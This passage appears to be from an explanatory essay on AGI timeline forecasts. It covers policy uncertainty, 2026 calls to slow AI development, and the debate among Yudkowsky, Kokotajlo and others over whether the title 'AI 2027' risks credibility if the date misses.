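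Expecting AGI soon also doesn't settle which policies a government should adopt. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by moving development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy was often unsure whether achieving such a goal would be good or bad. That is a harder problem than being unsure whether the goal is achievable, and a government has less time to solve it if AGI is close.

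In 2026, some AI company staff and leaders called for slower development. Expecting AGI soon is one reason to want this, but a company might also want it because its current systems are hard to control, or because it fears what competitors will do. The calls are therefore weak evidence about when these people expect AGI. A slowdown would also make forecasts harder to judge. If a government or the industry slows development because people fear AGI in 2029, and AGI then comes in 2035, the 2029 forecast will look wrong even though it may have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

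### What a failed date costs

Yudkowsky thought that if the title *AI 2027* damaged its writers' credibility, other people in AI safety would be harmed too. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen a different title if he had objected before publication. For a while, Kokotajlo had preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Yudkowsky accepted that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

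Others defended the title. One participant thought nobody would criticize the team for it if AI had clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that if it hadn't, a title with 2029 in it wouldn't have helped. Another argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see when they are wrong.

A commenter on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* worried more about outsiders who know a fair amount about AI. If they see people predict AGI within a year, mix up definitions and dismiss experts who disagree, they may decide that effective altruists don't know what they are talking about. The commenter found such forecasts no more credible than a claim that hostile aliens have a 10% chance of arriving this year.

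Early forecasts are more exposed to this embarrassment than late ones. If forecasters set a scenario in the year they think most likely, and give that year a 20% chance, they will publicly miss four times out of five even if they are perfectly calibrated. Someone who says 2060 can't be embarrassed until AGI arrives, and by then people who took their advice not to worry may have too little time to prepare. Kokotajlo and Lifland now both have medians later than 2027, so they will probably have to explain the title *AI 2027* even if their current forecasts are right.
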